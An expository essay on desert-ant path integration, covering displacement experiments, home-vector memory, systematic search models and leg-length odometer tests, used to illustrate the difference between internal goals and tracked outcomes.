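# Displaced desert ants and internally represented goals

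## How a desert ant finds its way home, and what it means to have a goal

*Cataglyphis* is a genus of fast, long-legged desert ants, and biologists have studied how its North African species navigate since the 1960s. A forager leaves the nest alone, winds about until it finds food, and then runs almost straight back to the nest entrance, which is often a small hole in the ground. If an experimenter picks the ant up at the food and sets it down on unfamiliar ground, it still runs the distance and direction that would have taken it home, then searches around the spot where the nest would have been. Biologists use this experiment to learn how the ant navigates, but it also bears on the more general question of when an animal or a machine holds a goal inside itself and when it simply follows signals from the thing it ends up reaching.

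### A lone forager on hot ground

Much of the work concerns one species, *Cataglyphis fortis*, which lives on the salt pans of Tunisia and feeds on insects and other arthropods killed by the heat. Unlike many other ants, it does not mark its routes with scent. Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, attribute this to the even scattering of its food over the pan and to the intense heat. The ground can reach 60°C, according to *Smells like home* (2009), and a scent mark would not last long on it.

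Desert ants travel far for their size. Bollig, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*, report that foraging runs cover more than a kilometre and last more than an hour. *The role of learning-walk related multisensory experience in rewiring visual circuits* (2022) reports that *Cataglyphis* foragers can end up 350 m or more from the nest. The ant weighs about 10 mg and its brain about 0.1 mg, according to Wehner (2003), *Desert ant navigation*.

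The salt pans are nearly featureless. Where other cues are missing, the ants build hills at their nest entrances and use them as landmarks, as the Max Planck Society's *Desert ants increase the visibility of their nest entrances* (2023) describes. Over the last stretch, they can also follow the carbon dioxide that drifts out of the nest. But a low hill and a faint plume are of little use to an ant a hundred metres away, which has to rely on information it carries with it.

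### Keeping a running sum

A desert ant keeps a running estimate of its distance and direction from the nest by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. The home vector is the direction and distance to the nest that path integration gives at any moment. The accumulator is the memory that holds the current result, and it reads zero at the nest.

The ant computes the sum from two measurements. It measures direction mainly with a sky compass. Sunlight scattered by the air is polarized, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly along one line, and these lines form a pattern across the sky that depends on the sun's position. Receptors along the upper rim of the ant's eye respond to this pattern. Wehner, Michel and Antonsen (1996), in *Visual navigation in insects*, argue that the ant compares the pattern with a fixed, simplified template. The match is best when the ant's body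 lines up with the direction of the sun or its opposite, and it gets worse as the ant turns away. Because the template is only roughly right, ants make errors when they learn a route under the whole sky and then run under only a small patch of it. The errors vanish when the ants see the same patch both times.

The ant measures distance mostly with a kind of stride counter, which adds strides to the total only while the ant's compass is also working. Wehner (2008), in *The architecture of the desert ant's navigational toolkit*, describes ants that learned the way through a tunnel with some stretches open to the sky and others covered. In a test tunnel that was open along its whole length, they searched at a distance that matched the combined length of the open stretches alone.

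The ant does not store the path and work out the way home at the end. It updates the vector as it goes. In the scheme that Wehner and colleagues set out, *r* is the ant's distance from the nest and ν (nu) is the direction in which the ant lies as seen from the nest. The ant now takes a small step of length Δs in the compass direction λ (lambda). The update is:

δ = λ − ν

Δr = Δs · cos δ

Δν = (Δs · sin δ) / r

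The angle δ (delta) measures how far the step departs from straight outward. A step straight outward (δ = 0) adds its whole length to *r* and doesn't change the direction. A step at right angles adds nothing to the distance but changes the direction. This change is smaller the farther out the ant is, which is why the last line divides by *r*. The angle Δν is in radians, and the formulas hold as long as Δs is much smaller than *r*. The home vector has length *r* and points opposite to ν.

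Suppose an ant walks 8 m east and then 6 m north. At the end of the eastward leg, *r* is 8 m and ν points due east. The first 10 cm northward are at right angles to ν, so *r* does not grow, but ν turns north by 0.1/8 radians, or about 0.7 degrees. As ν keeps turning, the northward steps become partly outward, and by the end of the leg each 10 cm adds 6 cm to *r*. At that point *r* is 10 m and ν points about 37 degrees north of east. The home vector is therefore 10 m long and leads 8 m west and 6 m south. The ant has walked 14 m, but any other path to the same place would have produced the same vector.

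The same sum is simpler in ordinary east–north coordinates, one of the forms Vickerstaff and Cheung (2010) compare in *Which coordinate system for modelling path integration?* The ant only has to add Δs · cos λ to one number and Δs · sin λ to another, with λ measured from east. The version with distance and angle requires dividing by *r*, which fails at the nest, where *r* is zero, and a searching ant crosses that point repeatedly. This is one reason Vickerstaff and Cheung favour something like the east–north form for a real nervous system. But they caution that the two forms are mathematically equivalent, and that an observer who sees only the ant's path will find it hard or impossible to tell which one its brain uses.

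Real ants get the sum slightly wrong, and their errors are systematic. Müller and Wehner (1988) trained ants to reach a feeder through channels with two straight legs and a bend, which left the sky visible but blocked the ants' view of their surroundings. They caught the ants at the feeder and released them on open ground. On average, the ants' heading was off from the true direction of home by an angle that depended on the sharpness of the bend and the relative length of the legs. A simple formula without trigonometry predicts these errors well.

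So the ant seems to compute an approximation, but its brain need not follow the formula that describes its errors, as Wehner and colleagues insist. A leaky accumulator, whose contents fade a little every second, produces similar errors because the first leg has had longer to fade than the second. With the fading rate that Vickerstaff and Cheung fitted to the channel data, the ant in the example would set off about 11 degrees too far south and end its straight run after about 5.8 m instead of 10 m. But the same model fits data from long straight runs only with a rate about ten times lower. In ordinary foraging, the errors mostly cancel because an ant on open ground turns left about as much as right.

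### The missile and the ship

A heat-seeking missile and a ship on dead reckoning can both reach their destinations, but they do it differently. The missile follows heat from its target. If the aircraft turns, the hot spot shifts in the missile's sensor and the missile turns too. The ship's navigator, with no coast in sight, estimates the ship's position from a log of its speeds and headings. If an unnoticed current carries the ship sideways, the log won't include that drift, and the ship will sail to the wrong stretch of coast.

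For the missile, the aircraft is a tracked outcome, meaning a state of the world whose own signals steer behaviour towards it. The ship depends on an internal goal state, something on board that determines where the crew steer, whether or not there is a harbour at the end.

The ship's "goal" can mean three things. It can mean the target, which is the harbour marked on the chart. It can also mean the distance to go, which is partly an estimate of where the ship is relative to the harbour. Or it can mean the stopping rule, the condition under which the crew take in sail and start looking for the entrance. If the ship ends up in the wrong place, any one of these may have been wrong.

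We can divide the ant's homing in the same way, into an estimate, a target and a stopping rule. In Wehner's 2008 model, the ant continually compares the current vector in its accumulator with a reference vector from memory and walks until the two match. For an ant that has gone 8 m east and 6 m north, the estimate is the current vector, (−8, −6). The reference vector is zero on the way home, so the target is a current vector of zero. The stopping rule is to end the straight run when the vectors match and, if the nest isn't there, begin searching. With a different reference vector, the same accumulator would guide the ant out to a feeder. Wehner presents the model as a set of assumptions that fits the behaviour, and different assumptions about where the accumulator resets would give a different model.

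The parts are worth keeping separate because they can vary separately. Vickerstaff and Cheung mention that under some conditions the Australian desert ant *Melophorus bagoti* runs only about half the distance that its home vector indicates. It may have misjudged the distance, or it may be breaking off early. The same uncertainty arises with *Cataglyphis*, which tends to stop short on long straight journeys. A leaky accumulator would produce a wrong estimate, which would explain this. But an ant with an accurate estimate might also do well to start searching early, if that made it more likely to come across familiar landmarks. An observer would see much the same behavior in both cases. People who study artificial agents have this difficulty too, when a system heads competently for the wrong place.

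Target, estimate and stopping rule are roles, and an ant's brain may not have a separate part for each. Vickerstaff and Cheung describe a model with no stopping rule. In their equations, the home vector acts on the ant's turning much as gravity acts on a damped pendulum, with a pull proportional to the remaining distance. Far from home, the pull is strong and quickly turns the ant towards home, but nearby it is too weak to keep the ant on course, and the path breaks up into loops around the place where the vector is zero. An observer would see a straight run followed by a search, even though nothing in the model checks whether the ant has arrived. The loops do not match those of real ants in detail, so the model does not prove that ants work this way, but it does show that a change in behaviour at the end of the vector need not come from a separate command to stop. The model also stores the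 target only as the zero point of a scale, and philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to representing a goal.

### What the behaviour is for

Evolutionary function is a separate matter. The function of a behaviour is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, and the function of the homing run is presumably to get the forager and its food back to the colony. In his 2003 essay, Wehner separates the question of how the ant's integrator works from the question of what the ant uses it for.

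An ant that runs to an empty patch of salt has failed completely at the function, though its accumulator, target and stopping rule may all be working as usual. Conversely, an inaccurate estimate can serve the function. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the angular errors from the two-leg channels help the ant by bending its course towards the first leg of its outward trip, where it is more likely to meet a route it has learned. If so, selection has favoured a slightly false estimate. The suggestion is plausible but far from settled. Vickerstaff and Cheung point out that the errors come from a very particular set-up and that nobody has rigorously excluded the other explanations.

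Either way, we can't tell from function what steers the ant. Selection would have favored an ant that got back to its nest, whether it homed like the missile or like the ship.

### Why it helps to move the ant

An ant's successful return doesn't show whether it steered by a signal from the nest or by a stored home vector. On an ordinary trip the vector ends at or near the nest, so either method could take the ant along the same line to the same hole. Observing more successful trips or measuring them more precisely would not help. To tell the two methods apart, an experimenter has to put the nest and the end of the vector in different places.

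In a displacement experiment, the experimenter moves the ant without letting it walk, so its position changes but its accumulator does not. If the ant that has gone 8 m east and 6 m north is carried another 100 m east, onto ground it has never seen, the real nest is about 108 m away, almost due west. An ant that steers by signals from the nest should head west if the signals reach that far, and should have no steady course if they do not. An ant that steers by its accumulator should run 10 m along (−8, −6) and start searching there. That empty spot is the fictive nest, where the nest would be if the ant had not been moved, and it lies 100 m east of the real one.

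*Ant Navigation: Fractional Use of the Home Vector* (2012) calls experiments of this kind the most conclusive evidence that an animal integrates its path, provided the new place has no familiar landmarks. An ant that recognised a bush could steer by it instead. Direction alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because an ant with only a habit of running south-west after a meal would also set off the right way. The point where the ant breaks off its straight run shows whether it has kept track of distance as well.

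Carrying the ant makes its estimate false but doesn't change its target. The ant still heads home, but as if from the place where it was picked up. A run to the fictive nest would therefore be good evidence that an internal state steers the ant. It would be weaker evidence that the ant stores a target separately from its estimate, because the ant would run to the same spot whether it compared its vector with a stored zero or its nervous system simply reduced the vector to zero as it ran.

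## Ants carried from the feeder to open ground

In 1904 the French psychologist Henri Piéron waited until a homing harvester ant had stepped onto a movable support, then carried the support to another place. The ant walked off parallel to its old course. After covering the distance that would have brought it to the nest, it turned about and searched. Bouvier, in *Orientation With The Ants*, an early twentieth-century account of such experiments, adds that the English naturalist John Lubbock had seen much the same thing earlier. Lubbock moved a beaker three inches while a yellow ant was busy with the larvae inside, and the ant set out for home nearly parallel to its usual road, but the result did not strike him as important.

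Victor Cornetz, an engineer in Algiers, repeated the test on foraging ants. He offered an ant food on a support and gently turned the support while the ant was choosing a piece. The ant still set off parallel to the line that would have led it home. When he carried an ant past its nest to the far side, it walked away from the nest.

These men agreed about the behaviour but not about its cause. Piéron thought that the ant had a muscular memory of its outward steps and retraced them. Cornetz objected in 1910 that homing ants do not retrace their paths, and by 1912 Piéron had partly conceded, according to *Desert ant navigation*. Muscular memory could at best supply the distance, not the direction, and *Estimation Of Distance* quotes Cornetz's remark that "a pedometer is not a compass." Felix Santschi, a Swiss physician in Tunisia, suggested that the ant adds up the effort of the trip out and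 allows for the weight of its load on the way back. That idea has not lasted, and Wehner and colleagues report that ants measured distance just as well when they carried up to four times their own weight.

### From the feeder to the painted grid

Rüdiger Wehner's group at the University of Zürich later made Piéron's test routine, working mostly with *C. fortis* on the flats near Mahares in Tunisia. The experimenters first teach the ants where to find food. In *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999) did this by moving a small piece of melon away from the nest in stages. They marked the ants that came to the feeder and let them travel between nest and feeder for several days. For the test, an experimenter catches a marked ant just after it has taken hold of its food, puts it in a small flask and carries it to a test ground where nothing looks familiar.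 The flask is dark, which disables the ant's compass and with it the stride counter, so movement inside the flask should not change the accumulator.

The test ground is flat and bare except for a painted grid of white lines, usually a metre apart. The experimenters release the ant there with a crumb in its jaws and draw its path by hand on graph paper with the same grid at a smaller scale. They generally test each ant only once, since it might learn from repeated displacement.

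Researchers then have to decide where the run home ends and the search begins. Merkle, Knaden and Wehner (2006), in *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, put the end of the run where the path turns by at least 30 degrees and does not return to its old direction within the next 3 m. In most cases the turn is sharp and easy to see. But as they point out, nobody can be sure that it marks the place where the ant expects its nest, because the ant might already have started its first search loop. So they also measured the centre of the search, which they took to be the half-metre square where the ant's path was densest.

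In the earlier example, an ant found food 8 m east and 6 m north of its nest. If an experimenter now carries it 50 m due north of the feeder, the nest will be about 57 m away, a little west of due south. If the ant follows signals from the nest, and can detect them from there, it should run in that direction and reach the nest. If it follows its home vector of (−8, −6), it should head 45 degrees farther west, run 10 m and stop 50 m due north of the nest. The ant could also reach the nest if it had somehow registered being carried and added that displacement to its sum, so reaching the nest would not show which of these two explanations was right. Stopping at the empty spot would rule out both.

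### Running to the fictive nest

Ants carried from the feeder to open ground run to, or close to, the place where the nest would be if they were still at the feeder. Collett and colleagues trained ants to walk to food through a 15 m channel that ran roughly east. Its walls hid the landscape but left a strip of sky in view. The test ground lay 70 m to the south-west, so the nest was roughly north-east of it. The 21 ants they released there ran almost exactly west, on an average bearing of 273 degrees, and individual ants scattered around that bearing by only about 6 degrees. This was the direction home from the feeder, but it took them away from the real nest.

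The ants were less exact about distance, starting to search after 11.1 m on average, nearly 4 m short of the fictive nest. Ants do better in a test channel that resembles the one they learned. In *Time-courses of memory decay in vector-based and landmark-based systems of navigation*, Ziegler and Wehner (1997) trained ants to a feeder 12 m along a channel and released them in a parallel one, where half of them had turned round by 12.9 m. The outbound trips were similar in both experiments, so an accumulator that underestimated the distance in one should presumably have done so in the other. Part of the shortfall on open ground may therefore come from the stopping rule, if ants end the homeward run sooner where their surroundings do not match those of the outbound trip. *Novel landmark guided routes in ants* mentions a similar contrast in the Australian *Melophorus bagoti*, which runs only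 part of its vector on unfamiliar open ground but all of it in a familiar-looking channel.

An ant trained to a feeder has made the same trip dozens of times, so it might be repeating a practised run home rather than using a sum of that day's outward path. To rule this out, experimenters in a salt pan near Menzel Chaker, also in Tunisia, let ants forage freely. They recorded the shortest trips on paper with the help of a painted grid. On longer trips, one person walked about 2 m behind the ant with a GPS receiver, copying its movements. The experimenters caught the ants 5 m, 50 m or more than 150 m from the nest, gave them a biscuit crumb, and moved some of them 60 m sideways, at right angles to the line between ant and nest. The farthest group had reached an average of 183 m from the nest, and one ant had reached 326 m. The nest lay deep in the pan with nothing conspicuous near it.

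Displaced ants headed in the same direction as ants released at the feeder. After a trip of 50 m, their searches centred on a point a median of 5.9 m from the fictive nest. After the longest trips, the average was 14.5 m. The fictive nest was 60 m from the real one, so the ants were clearly heading for the fictive nest. Some of the long-distance ants curved on their way home and may also have used the slope of the ground or the distant skyline, so path integration may not fully explain their accuracy. The experimenters followed the searches for up to 45 minutes, and in that time only 3 of the 20 displaced ants from the longest trips found the real nest, and none of the 20 from 50 m did.

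According to *Novel landmark guided routes in ants*, running off the vector is still sensible for a displaced ant. The ant cannot tell how far or in which direction it has been carried, and natural accidents probably move ants less than the length of their vector. Usually only experimenters carry ants as far as 60 m. If a gust blows an ant 2 m to one side when it has 10 m to go, and the ant then runs off its vector, it ends up 2 m from the nest.

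### Ants with no vector left

The ants above are full-vector ants, because the experimenter caught them at the food, before they had run any of the home vector. Their behaviour might have a cause unrelated to the vector. Perhaps any ant released from a flask with a crumb in its jaws runs in the direction it usually takes with food. The obvious control is a zero-vector ant, which the experimenter catches as it reaches the nest after its trip home, when its vector is zero.

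Merkle and Wehner (2009), in *How flexible is the systematic search behaviour of desert ants?*, came closest to changing only the vector. They trained their ants to one feeder, 20 m south of the nest, and let them pick up food and start for home. They caught 50 ants halfway, 50 three-quarters of the way and 50 just before they entered the nest, then released each with a crumb on the same unfamiliar ground. The ants caught halfway ran the rest of their vector before searching, while those caught at the nest entrance searched at once.

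The middle group, which still had 5 m to run, behaved less consistently, with 33 ants running towards the fictive nest and 17 searching immediately. Merkle and Wehner suspected that the transfer had disturbed these 17 and excluded them when measuring the searches. They may be right, but the result also means that whatever makes an ant start searching can override a short remaining vector.

Ziegler and Wehner measured the contrast in direction by drawing a circle of 5 m radius around the release point and noting where each ant first crossed it. They used the crossings to compute a score that is 1 if every ant crosses exactly in the home direction and close to 0 if the crossings are spread evenly in all directions. The score was 0.97 for 33 full-vector ants and 0.10, no better than chance, for 24 ants that had no vector and no training to a particular feeder.

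Wehner and colleagues describe a zero-vector ant's search as centred on the point of release, with no bias towards the direction of its previous run home. *The guidance of desert ants by extended landmarks* explains why. The ant's vector is close to zero when the experimenter catches it, and still is when the ant comes out of the flask. As soon as the ant walks away, its accumulator starts to fill again, and the new vector points back to the release point, which is the fictive nest for this ant.

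A habit of heading one way with food could explain Ziegler and Wehner's scores, because their ants without a vector had no such training, but not Merkle and Wehner's results, because their ants from the nest entrance had the same training and the same crumb as those from halfway. Seeing the feeder doesn't restore the vector either. Ziegler and Wehner note that when an experimenter returns an ant to the feeder just after it has come home, it searches there in all directions instead of running home again. Bouvier describes a rough forerunner of this control, in which experimenters took ants as they left the nest, before they had built up a vector, and set them down some way off. A *Cataglyphis* set down only 2 m from its nest walked a long way before finding it, and one at 200 m searched for a day without success.

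In the terms used for the ship, full-vector and zero-vector ants differ in their estimate, but nothing suggests that they differ in their target. Both go to the place where the accumulator reads zero, and for an ant taken from the nest entrance, it already reads zero at release.

### How long the vector lasts

A heat-seeking missile can't steer toward its target once it loses the target's heat. An ant in a flask also receives no signals from its nest, and Ziegler and Wehner tested how long ants can still head for home without them. They kept full-vector ants in captivity under natural light, with water and sugar, and released them after one to ten days at about the time of day they had trained.

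The directional score fell from 0.97 to 0.65 after one day and 0.39 after two. It was 0.50 after four days, when the ants as a group still favoured the home direction. After six days it was 0.25, and Ziegler and Wehner could no longer tell the ants' choices from chance. The decline fits an exponential curve with a time constant of 4.5 days, the time the score takes to drop to about 37 per cent of its starting value.

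The memory for distance faded in a similar way. In the channel test, ants fresh from the feeder typically turned round within 1.1 m of the right place. The typical error rose to 2.5 m after two days in captivity, 3.6 m after four days and 8.2 m after six. By then the turning points were spread along the whole 25 m of the test channel. The median run was still 12.7 m, so a median can look accurate even when individual ants have lost the distance altogether. The time constant for the decay was 2.5 days. Ziegler and Wehner do not conclude that the ant keeps distance and direction in separate memories, because they had to calculate accuracy differently in the two tests.

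A captive ant that no longer runs home might have lost either its vector or its motivation to go home. Two observations favour the first explanation. The ants walked as fast after ten days as they had at the start. And 64 per cent of ants that had learned three black cylinders around their nest still searched in the right place among such cylinders after 20 days in captivity. Ziegler and Wehner think that the others had probably lost their motivation. In most of the ants, the estimate fades within days while the tendency to go home lasts for weeks, which is some evidence that the two are separate. The experiments don't show whether the vector itself has gone or whether the ant can no longer retrieve it.

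### Stopping short after long trips

Sommer and Wehner (2003), in *The ant's estimation of distance travelled*, measured how ants' errors in distance grow with the length of the trip. They trained ants in channels at seven distances between 0.5 m and 50 m, released 25 ants from each distance in a longer parallel channel, and recorded every U-turn for five minutes. From 25 m upwards, the ants fell increasingly short of the training distance. Their fitted curves put the first turn after a 50 m trip at about 42 m and the centre of the search at just under 40 m.

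A straight line fits these data badly. Two curved lines fit them about equally well. One describes an accumulator in which each further metre counts for less the farther the ant has already gone. The other describes a leaky accumulator, with

y = 118.5 · (1 − e^(−0.0086·x)) + 0.7

where *x* is the true distance in metres and *y* is the point of the first turn. The term in brackets approaches 1 on very long trips, so an accumulator of this kind fills up at about 120 m. At the speed at which the ants walk, the leak has a time constant of roughly 600 seconds.

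Neither feature fits well with the other experiments. An accumulator that lost its contents with a time constant of 600 seconds would be almost empty after an hour, but Ziegler and Wehner's ants still ran a median of 12.8 m after two days in captivity, when the true distance was 12 m. If there is a leak, either it must depend on walking or the ant must copy the finished vector into a more durable memory. With a limit of 120 m, the formula predicts a run of about 95 m for a trip of 183 m at Menzel Chaker, almost 90 m too short. The ants there searched on average within about 15 m of the fictive nest.

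The formula was not meant for such distances, and Sommer and Wehner asked whether ants from the big salt pans, which forage much farther than those near Mahares, would show the same curve. Still, the mismatch makes it risky to treat the undershoot as just a measuring error. Sommer and Wehner, too, think stopping early may help the ant meet its familiar route, because more of the "blur circle" in which it may end up then overlaps with that route.

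### A search around nothing

According to Wehner, Gallizzi and colleagues (2002), an ant on a bare salt pan that has run off its vector without finding the nest has only one remedy, a systematic search. The Zürich group had worked out the form of this search by 1981, from *C. bicolor* and *C. albicans*. The ant repeatedly loops out from the end of its run and back again, changing direction each time, and the loops get larger. Within an hour the search spreads over about 10,000 square metres, and some of the *C. albicans* ants walked more than a kilometre in that time without slowing down. The search stayed centred on its starting point. How densely an ant covered a patch of ground depended on the patch's distance from the centre, and hardly at all on its direction.

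Vickerstaff and Merkle (2012), in *Path integration mediated systematic search*, explain why walking outwards in a spiral would be a poor way for the ant to search for its nest. The ant notices the entrance only from about 2 or 3 cm away, and sometimes misses it even then. Its path integrator also keeps making errors during the search, so the turns of the spiral would be unevenly spaced. If the ant passed the entrance without noticing it, an ever-widening spiral would never bring it back.

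The 1981 study set out a model of a search that allows for such misses. The ant's surroundings can stand as a map of small patches, each with a probability that the nest is there. At the outset the probabilities form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) hill around the end of the vector. At distance *r* from the centre they are proportional to

e^(−r² / 2σ²)

where σ (sigma) stands for the usual size of the ant's navigational error. The ant then crosses a patch whose probability is *p* and finds nothing. If the nest had been in that patch, the ant would have noticed it with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, which says how much a new observation should change a probability, the patch now has the probability

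p · (1 − q) / (1 − p · q)

and every other patch has its old probability divided by (1 − p · q). The patch the ant has just searched goes down and all the rest go up slightly.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces loops. Suppose the central patch starts with a probability of 10 per cent and a patch farther out with 5 per cent, and *q* is 0.6. The ant searches the centre and finds nothing, so the centre drops to 4.3 per cent, the outer patch rises to 5.3 per cent, and the ant does better to go out. It finds nothing there either, so the outer patch drops to 2.2 per cent, the centre rises to 4.4 per cent, and the ant does better to go back. With each round, more of the probability lies farther out, so the excursions lengthen. If *q* were 1, a single visit would reduce the centre to zero, the ant would have no reason to return, and something like the spiral would be the best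 plan.

The model turns the map into a path by splitting the ant's movement into two parts. Movement towards or away from the centre follows the current probabilities, and sideways movement varies at random. The simulated paths looked much like the real ones, and the Zürich group concluded that the ants' search is suited to finding the nest as fast as possible. The ants' searching is densest in the middle and thins out like a bell curve, much as the initial probabilities do, but Vickerstaff and Merkle caution that the best way to spread a search need not have the same shape as those probabilities.

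Vickerstaff and Merkle's model also accounts for the errors that build up during the search. It continually updates the probabilities of how far off the ant's estimate of its position may be, and at each moment selects the step most likely to find the nest. In simulations, it found the nest more efficiently than three simpler strategies, including a spiral. Vickerstaff and Merkle doubt that an ant's brain could carry out such a calculation explicitly, but they think a much simpler rule might do almost as well.

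Several simpler rules do produce the loops. Waldner and Merkle (2018), in *A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations*, recall that Müller and Wehner managed it in 1994 with a spiral that the ant keeps breaking off to run straight back to the start, each spiral being wider than the last. Waldner and Merkle's own model has no spiral and no probabilities. The simulated ant takes steps of equal length *s*, and the angle γ (gamma) between its step and the direction straight outward grows by the same few degrees each time. That alone gives curved paths, but they stay clear of the centre. So the model changes the outward part of each step from *s* · cos γ to

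s · (cos γ − b · |cos γ|)

When *b* is 0.2, an outward step takes the ant 80 per cent as far out as it otherwise would, and an inward step takes it 120 per cent as far in. This slight inward bias is enough to bring every loop back to the middle. With some random disturbance added, the paths resemble those of real ants. An ant therefore doesn't need a map of probabilities to search as if it had one.

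All the models use the home vector. An ant that repeatedly returns to the same bare spot over a kilometre of walking must know where the spot is, and Vickerstaff and Merkle take these returns to imply that path integration is still running. The accumulator therefore keeps running when the straight run ends, and only the ant's use of it changes. Once the ant has overshot the zero point, the vector leads back to it.

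Each ant also returns to its own spot. Merkle and colleagues compared the place where each ant's straight run ended with the centre of its later search. Among ants from feeders 10 m and 20 m away, the centre of an ant's search was closer to the end of its own run than other ants' search centres were. For ants from 5 m, the difference was too small to be significant. If something on the test ground had been attracting the ants, they should all have gathered around the same place.

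### Wider loops after longer trips

Path integration gets less accurate with distance, and the ants widen their searches to match. Merkle and colleagues found that the median distance between the search centre and the fictive nest was 2.0 m after a trip to a feeder 5 m away, 3.0 m after 10 m and 4.3 m after 20 m. The ants from 10 m and 20 m also searched a much larger area from the start than those from 5 m. In the Gaussian model, this corresponds to a larger σ, which makes the hill broader and flatter. Merkle and colleagues describe this in terms of the ant's confidence in its path integrator.

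As Merkle and colleagues acknowledge, an ant cannot measure its own error. It can only use something that tends to vary with that error. To identify this cue, the same group compared ants that had found food equally far from the nest but had walked different distances. *Desert ants use foraging distance to adapt the nest search* (2010) reports that the width of the search depended on how far the ants had ventured from the nest, which is the length of the home vector. An ant could do this by following a fixed rule that widens its search loops when the vector is longer. The rule would have the same effect as an inner sense of doubt without requiring the ant to have one.

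Vector length alone does not determine how widely an ant searches. The ants that Merkle and Wehner caught at different stages of the trip home had all been 20 m from the nest, but some searched more widely than others. The table gives the median distance between an ant's path and the centre of its search over the first 50 m of searching. The first and last rows come from earlier experiments on the same colony, and the ants in the last row had trained to a feeder only 10 m from the nest.

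| Place of capture | Number of ants | Median distance from search centre |
|---|---|---|
| At the feeder | 50 | 4.03 m |
| Halfway home | 44 | 3.43 m |
| Three-quarters of the way home | 26 | 3.34 m |
| At the nest entrance | 49 | 2.48 m |
| Just outside the nest, on the way out | 20 | 1.60 m |

Merkle and Wehner favor the explanation that the ants pick up familiar cues on their way home, especially near the nest, and so search more narrowly. But the ants in the upper rows had also run farther across unfamiliar ground before they began to search, which Merkle and Wehner acknowledge could have widened their loops instead. The last row points to another cause, the accumulator, which an ant resets only when it enters the nest. Ants caught at the entrance therefore start their search with all the errors of the trip still in the sum, whereas ants that have just come out start without them.

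### Still looking in the wrong place

The search shows that the nest's absence affects the ant's behavior. An ant that finds the entrance goes in, while a displaced ant that doesn't find it keeps walking in a different pattern from before, rather than acting as if it had arrived. The process inside the ant may be simple. In the damped-pendulum model, the loops appear without any check for the nest, and perhaps a real ant just never receives the signal that would have ended the trip.

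The ant widens its search but keeps the same centre, so it does not behave as if it had been wrong about the place. The probability model has the same limitation, because its probability distribution has only one peak, and no number of failed visits will produce a second one 50 m away. A human navigator who had searched the expected spot for an hour might begin to wonder whether something had carried the ship off course, but the ants' paths show no sign of such a revision.

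An ant searching 50 m north of its nest has almost no chance of finding it. If its search spread over a roughly circular patch of 10,000 square metres, the patch would reach about 56 m from the centre, so the nest would lie just inside the edge, where the search is thinnest. An ant that can detect the entrance from 2 or 3 cm on either side scans about 50 square metres in a kilometre of walking, or half a per cent of the patch. Most of that area is near the fictive nest, where the ant has already looked many times.

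## Ants on stilts and stumps

A displaced ant runs roughly the distance that would have taken it home from where it was picked up. The distance it covers is nearly the same as the distance it registers, so displacement alone can't show that the registered distance determines where it stops. To separate the two, an experimenter has to make the ant mismeasure its run home without changing how far it walked out.

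In *The Ant Odometer*, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006) changed the length of ants' legs at the feeder to test Piéron's idea that an ant measures distance by its own leg movements. They call the mechanism a step integrator because the ant probably adds up some signal that comes with each stride, rather than counting strides. If an ant walks out on normal legs and home on longer ones, each stride home covers more ground than each stride out, so it should run too far. On shortened legs, it should stop too soon.

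### Legs altered at the feeder

The ants, *C. fortis* from nests near Mahares, learned to walk 10 m along a narrow metal channel to a feeder. The channel had plain grey walls and a floor coated with sand too fine for the ants to see the grains. The experimenters caught trained ants at the feeder, altered their legs and offered them food. Once an ant had picked up a piece, they released the ant in a parallel channel 24 m long. Ants searching systematically in a channel pace back and forth, and the experimenters took the median of the first six turning points as the centre of the search.

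To make stilts, they glued pig bristles to the legs so that the tips stuck out about 1 mm beyond the feet. This added 2 to 3 mm to the effective leg length, because an ant normally walks with much of its foot flat on the ground. To make stumps, they either removed the feet or cut the legs halfway along the tibia, the segment above the foot. The 2006 paper covers the stilts and the stumps cut at the tibia, and *The desert ant odometer* (2007), by the same three researchers, adds the ants without feet.

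The table gives the median search centre for each group of 25 ants. The last column comes from a second test, in which the ants had also walked out on their altered legs.

| Legs on the way home | Walked out on normal legs | Walked out on altered legs |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | – |
| Feet removed | 6.95 m | 9.55 m |
| Cut at mid-tibia | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

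Ants that got their stilts at the feeder ran 50% farther than normal ants. Both groups with shortened legs stopped well short, and the difference between them was not significant. All the ants in the middle column had walked out the same distance on normal legs, so the outbound trip can't explain the differences.

Ants on stilts ran too far to have been measuring distance by walking time. Normal ants averaged 0.31 m per second, so their run home took about 33 seconds. Ants on stilts were slightly slower, at 0.29 m per second, and would have run 9.5 m in that time, but they actually ran 15.30 m. Walking time fits the results better for ants with the shorter stumps. They managed only 0.14 m per second and would have covered 4.6 m in 33 seconds, which is not far from the 5.75 m they actually ran.

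### The second test

After the first test, the experimenters put the ants back in their nest. When the ants returned to the feeder on one of the following days, the experimenters caught them and released them in the test channel as before. This time all the groups searched close to 10 m, with no significant difference between them.

Pain or fatigue from walking on stumps does not explain why the ants stopped early in the first test, because they did not stop early on the same stumps in the second. The only difference was that in the second test they had also walked to the feeder on stumps. A step integrator explains this result. An ant on stumps takes more strides to reach the feeder, and the same number of short strides takes it back over the same distance.

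It would be odd for an injury to make the ants on stilts run 5 m too far, though a fresh wound might still have had some effect in the first test that had worn off by the second. In a later experiment at Mahares, the experimenters cut two of the ants' six legs too short to reach the ground, or removed them, and tested the ants immediately. These ants stumbled on almost every other stride, but they searched at 10.6 to 10.8 m, compared with 10.2 m for intact ants. Ronacher (2020), in *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, adds that walking backwards hardly affects the ants' estimates either.

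### Strides times stride length

If an ant takes *N* strides of length *s* on the way out, it covers a distance D = N · s. If it takes the same number of strides home but their length is now s′, it covers

D′ = N · s′ = D · (s′ / s)

Nobody could film a whole run closely enough to measure the strides, so Wittlinger and colleagues filmed other ants in a small pen with a high-speed camera. The strides averaged 13.0 mm on normal legs, 14.8 mm on stilts and 8.6 mm on stumps. A normal ant therefore needs about 770 strides to cover 10 m. The same number would take it 11.4 m on stilts and 6.6 m on stumps. In the actual runs, ants on stumps stopped short and ants on stilts overshot, as predicted, but the ants on stilts went much farther than 11.4 m.

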